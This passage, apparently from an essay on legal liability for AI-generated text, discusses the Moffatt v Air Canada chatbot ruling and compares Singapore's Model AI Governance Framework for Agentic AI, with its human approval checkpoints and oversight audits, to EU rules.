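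Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. The link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

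The decision has limited value as precedent. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia, and the claim was small. The case also concerned an answer to one customer, who spent money because of it. A reader of a public post may find it harder to prove that the publisher owed them a duty of care, or that the post caused their loss. The tribunal didn't consider whether a careful human review would have been a defence.

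Its reasoning is still persuasive because it applies an ordinary rule about careless statements, not a special theory of AI. If the railway's agent publishes a wrong time for the last train and a passenger has to pay for a taxi, the railway is unlikely to have a good defence in saying that the agent wrote it. A record of a proper check might help the railway argue that it took reasonable care. Evidence also mattered in Moffatt's case, where Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer but Air Canada did not give the tribunal the relevant text of the fare conditions it relied on.

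### Singapore's framework for agents

Official guidance outside the EU deals with agents more directly. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It is voluntary, but a company that ignores it remains responsible under existing law for what its agents do.

Under the framework, companies should limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, and define checkpoints where a person has to approve an action. It recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as sending communications. Sending a newsletter would clearly count as irreversible, but publishing a blog post is a less clear case because it can be partly reversed. The framework also recommends training the people who approve actions, regularly auditing whether their oversight works, and having a way to take a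 malfunctioning agent offline.

Singapore's framework is closer to a confirmation gate than Article 50(4) is, because it starts from the consequences of an action. The EU rule depends on what a text contains and whether a person reviewed it, and a publisher can skip the review by labelling the text for readers. Under Singapore's framework, a label wouldn't remove the reason to review a newsletter. A railway that follows both could label its routine notices and still require an editor's approval for the newsletter. The framework's request for audits also addresses a weakness that Article 14 does not, and planting errors would be one way to do those audits.
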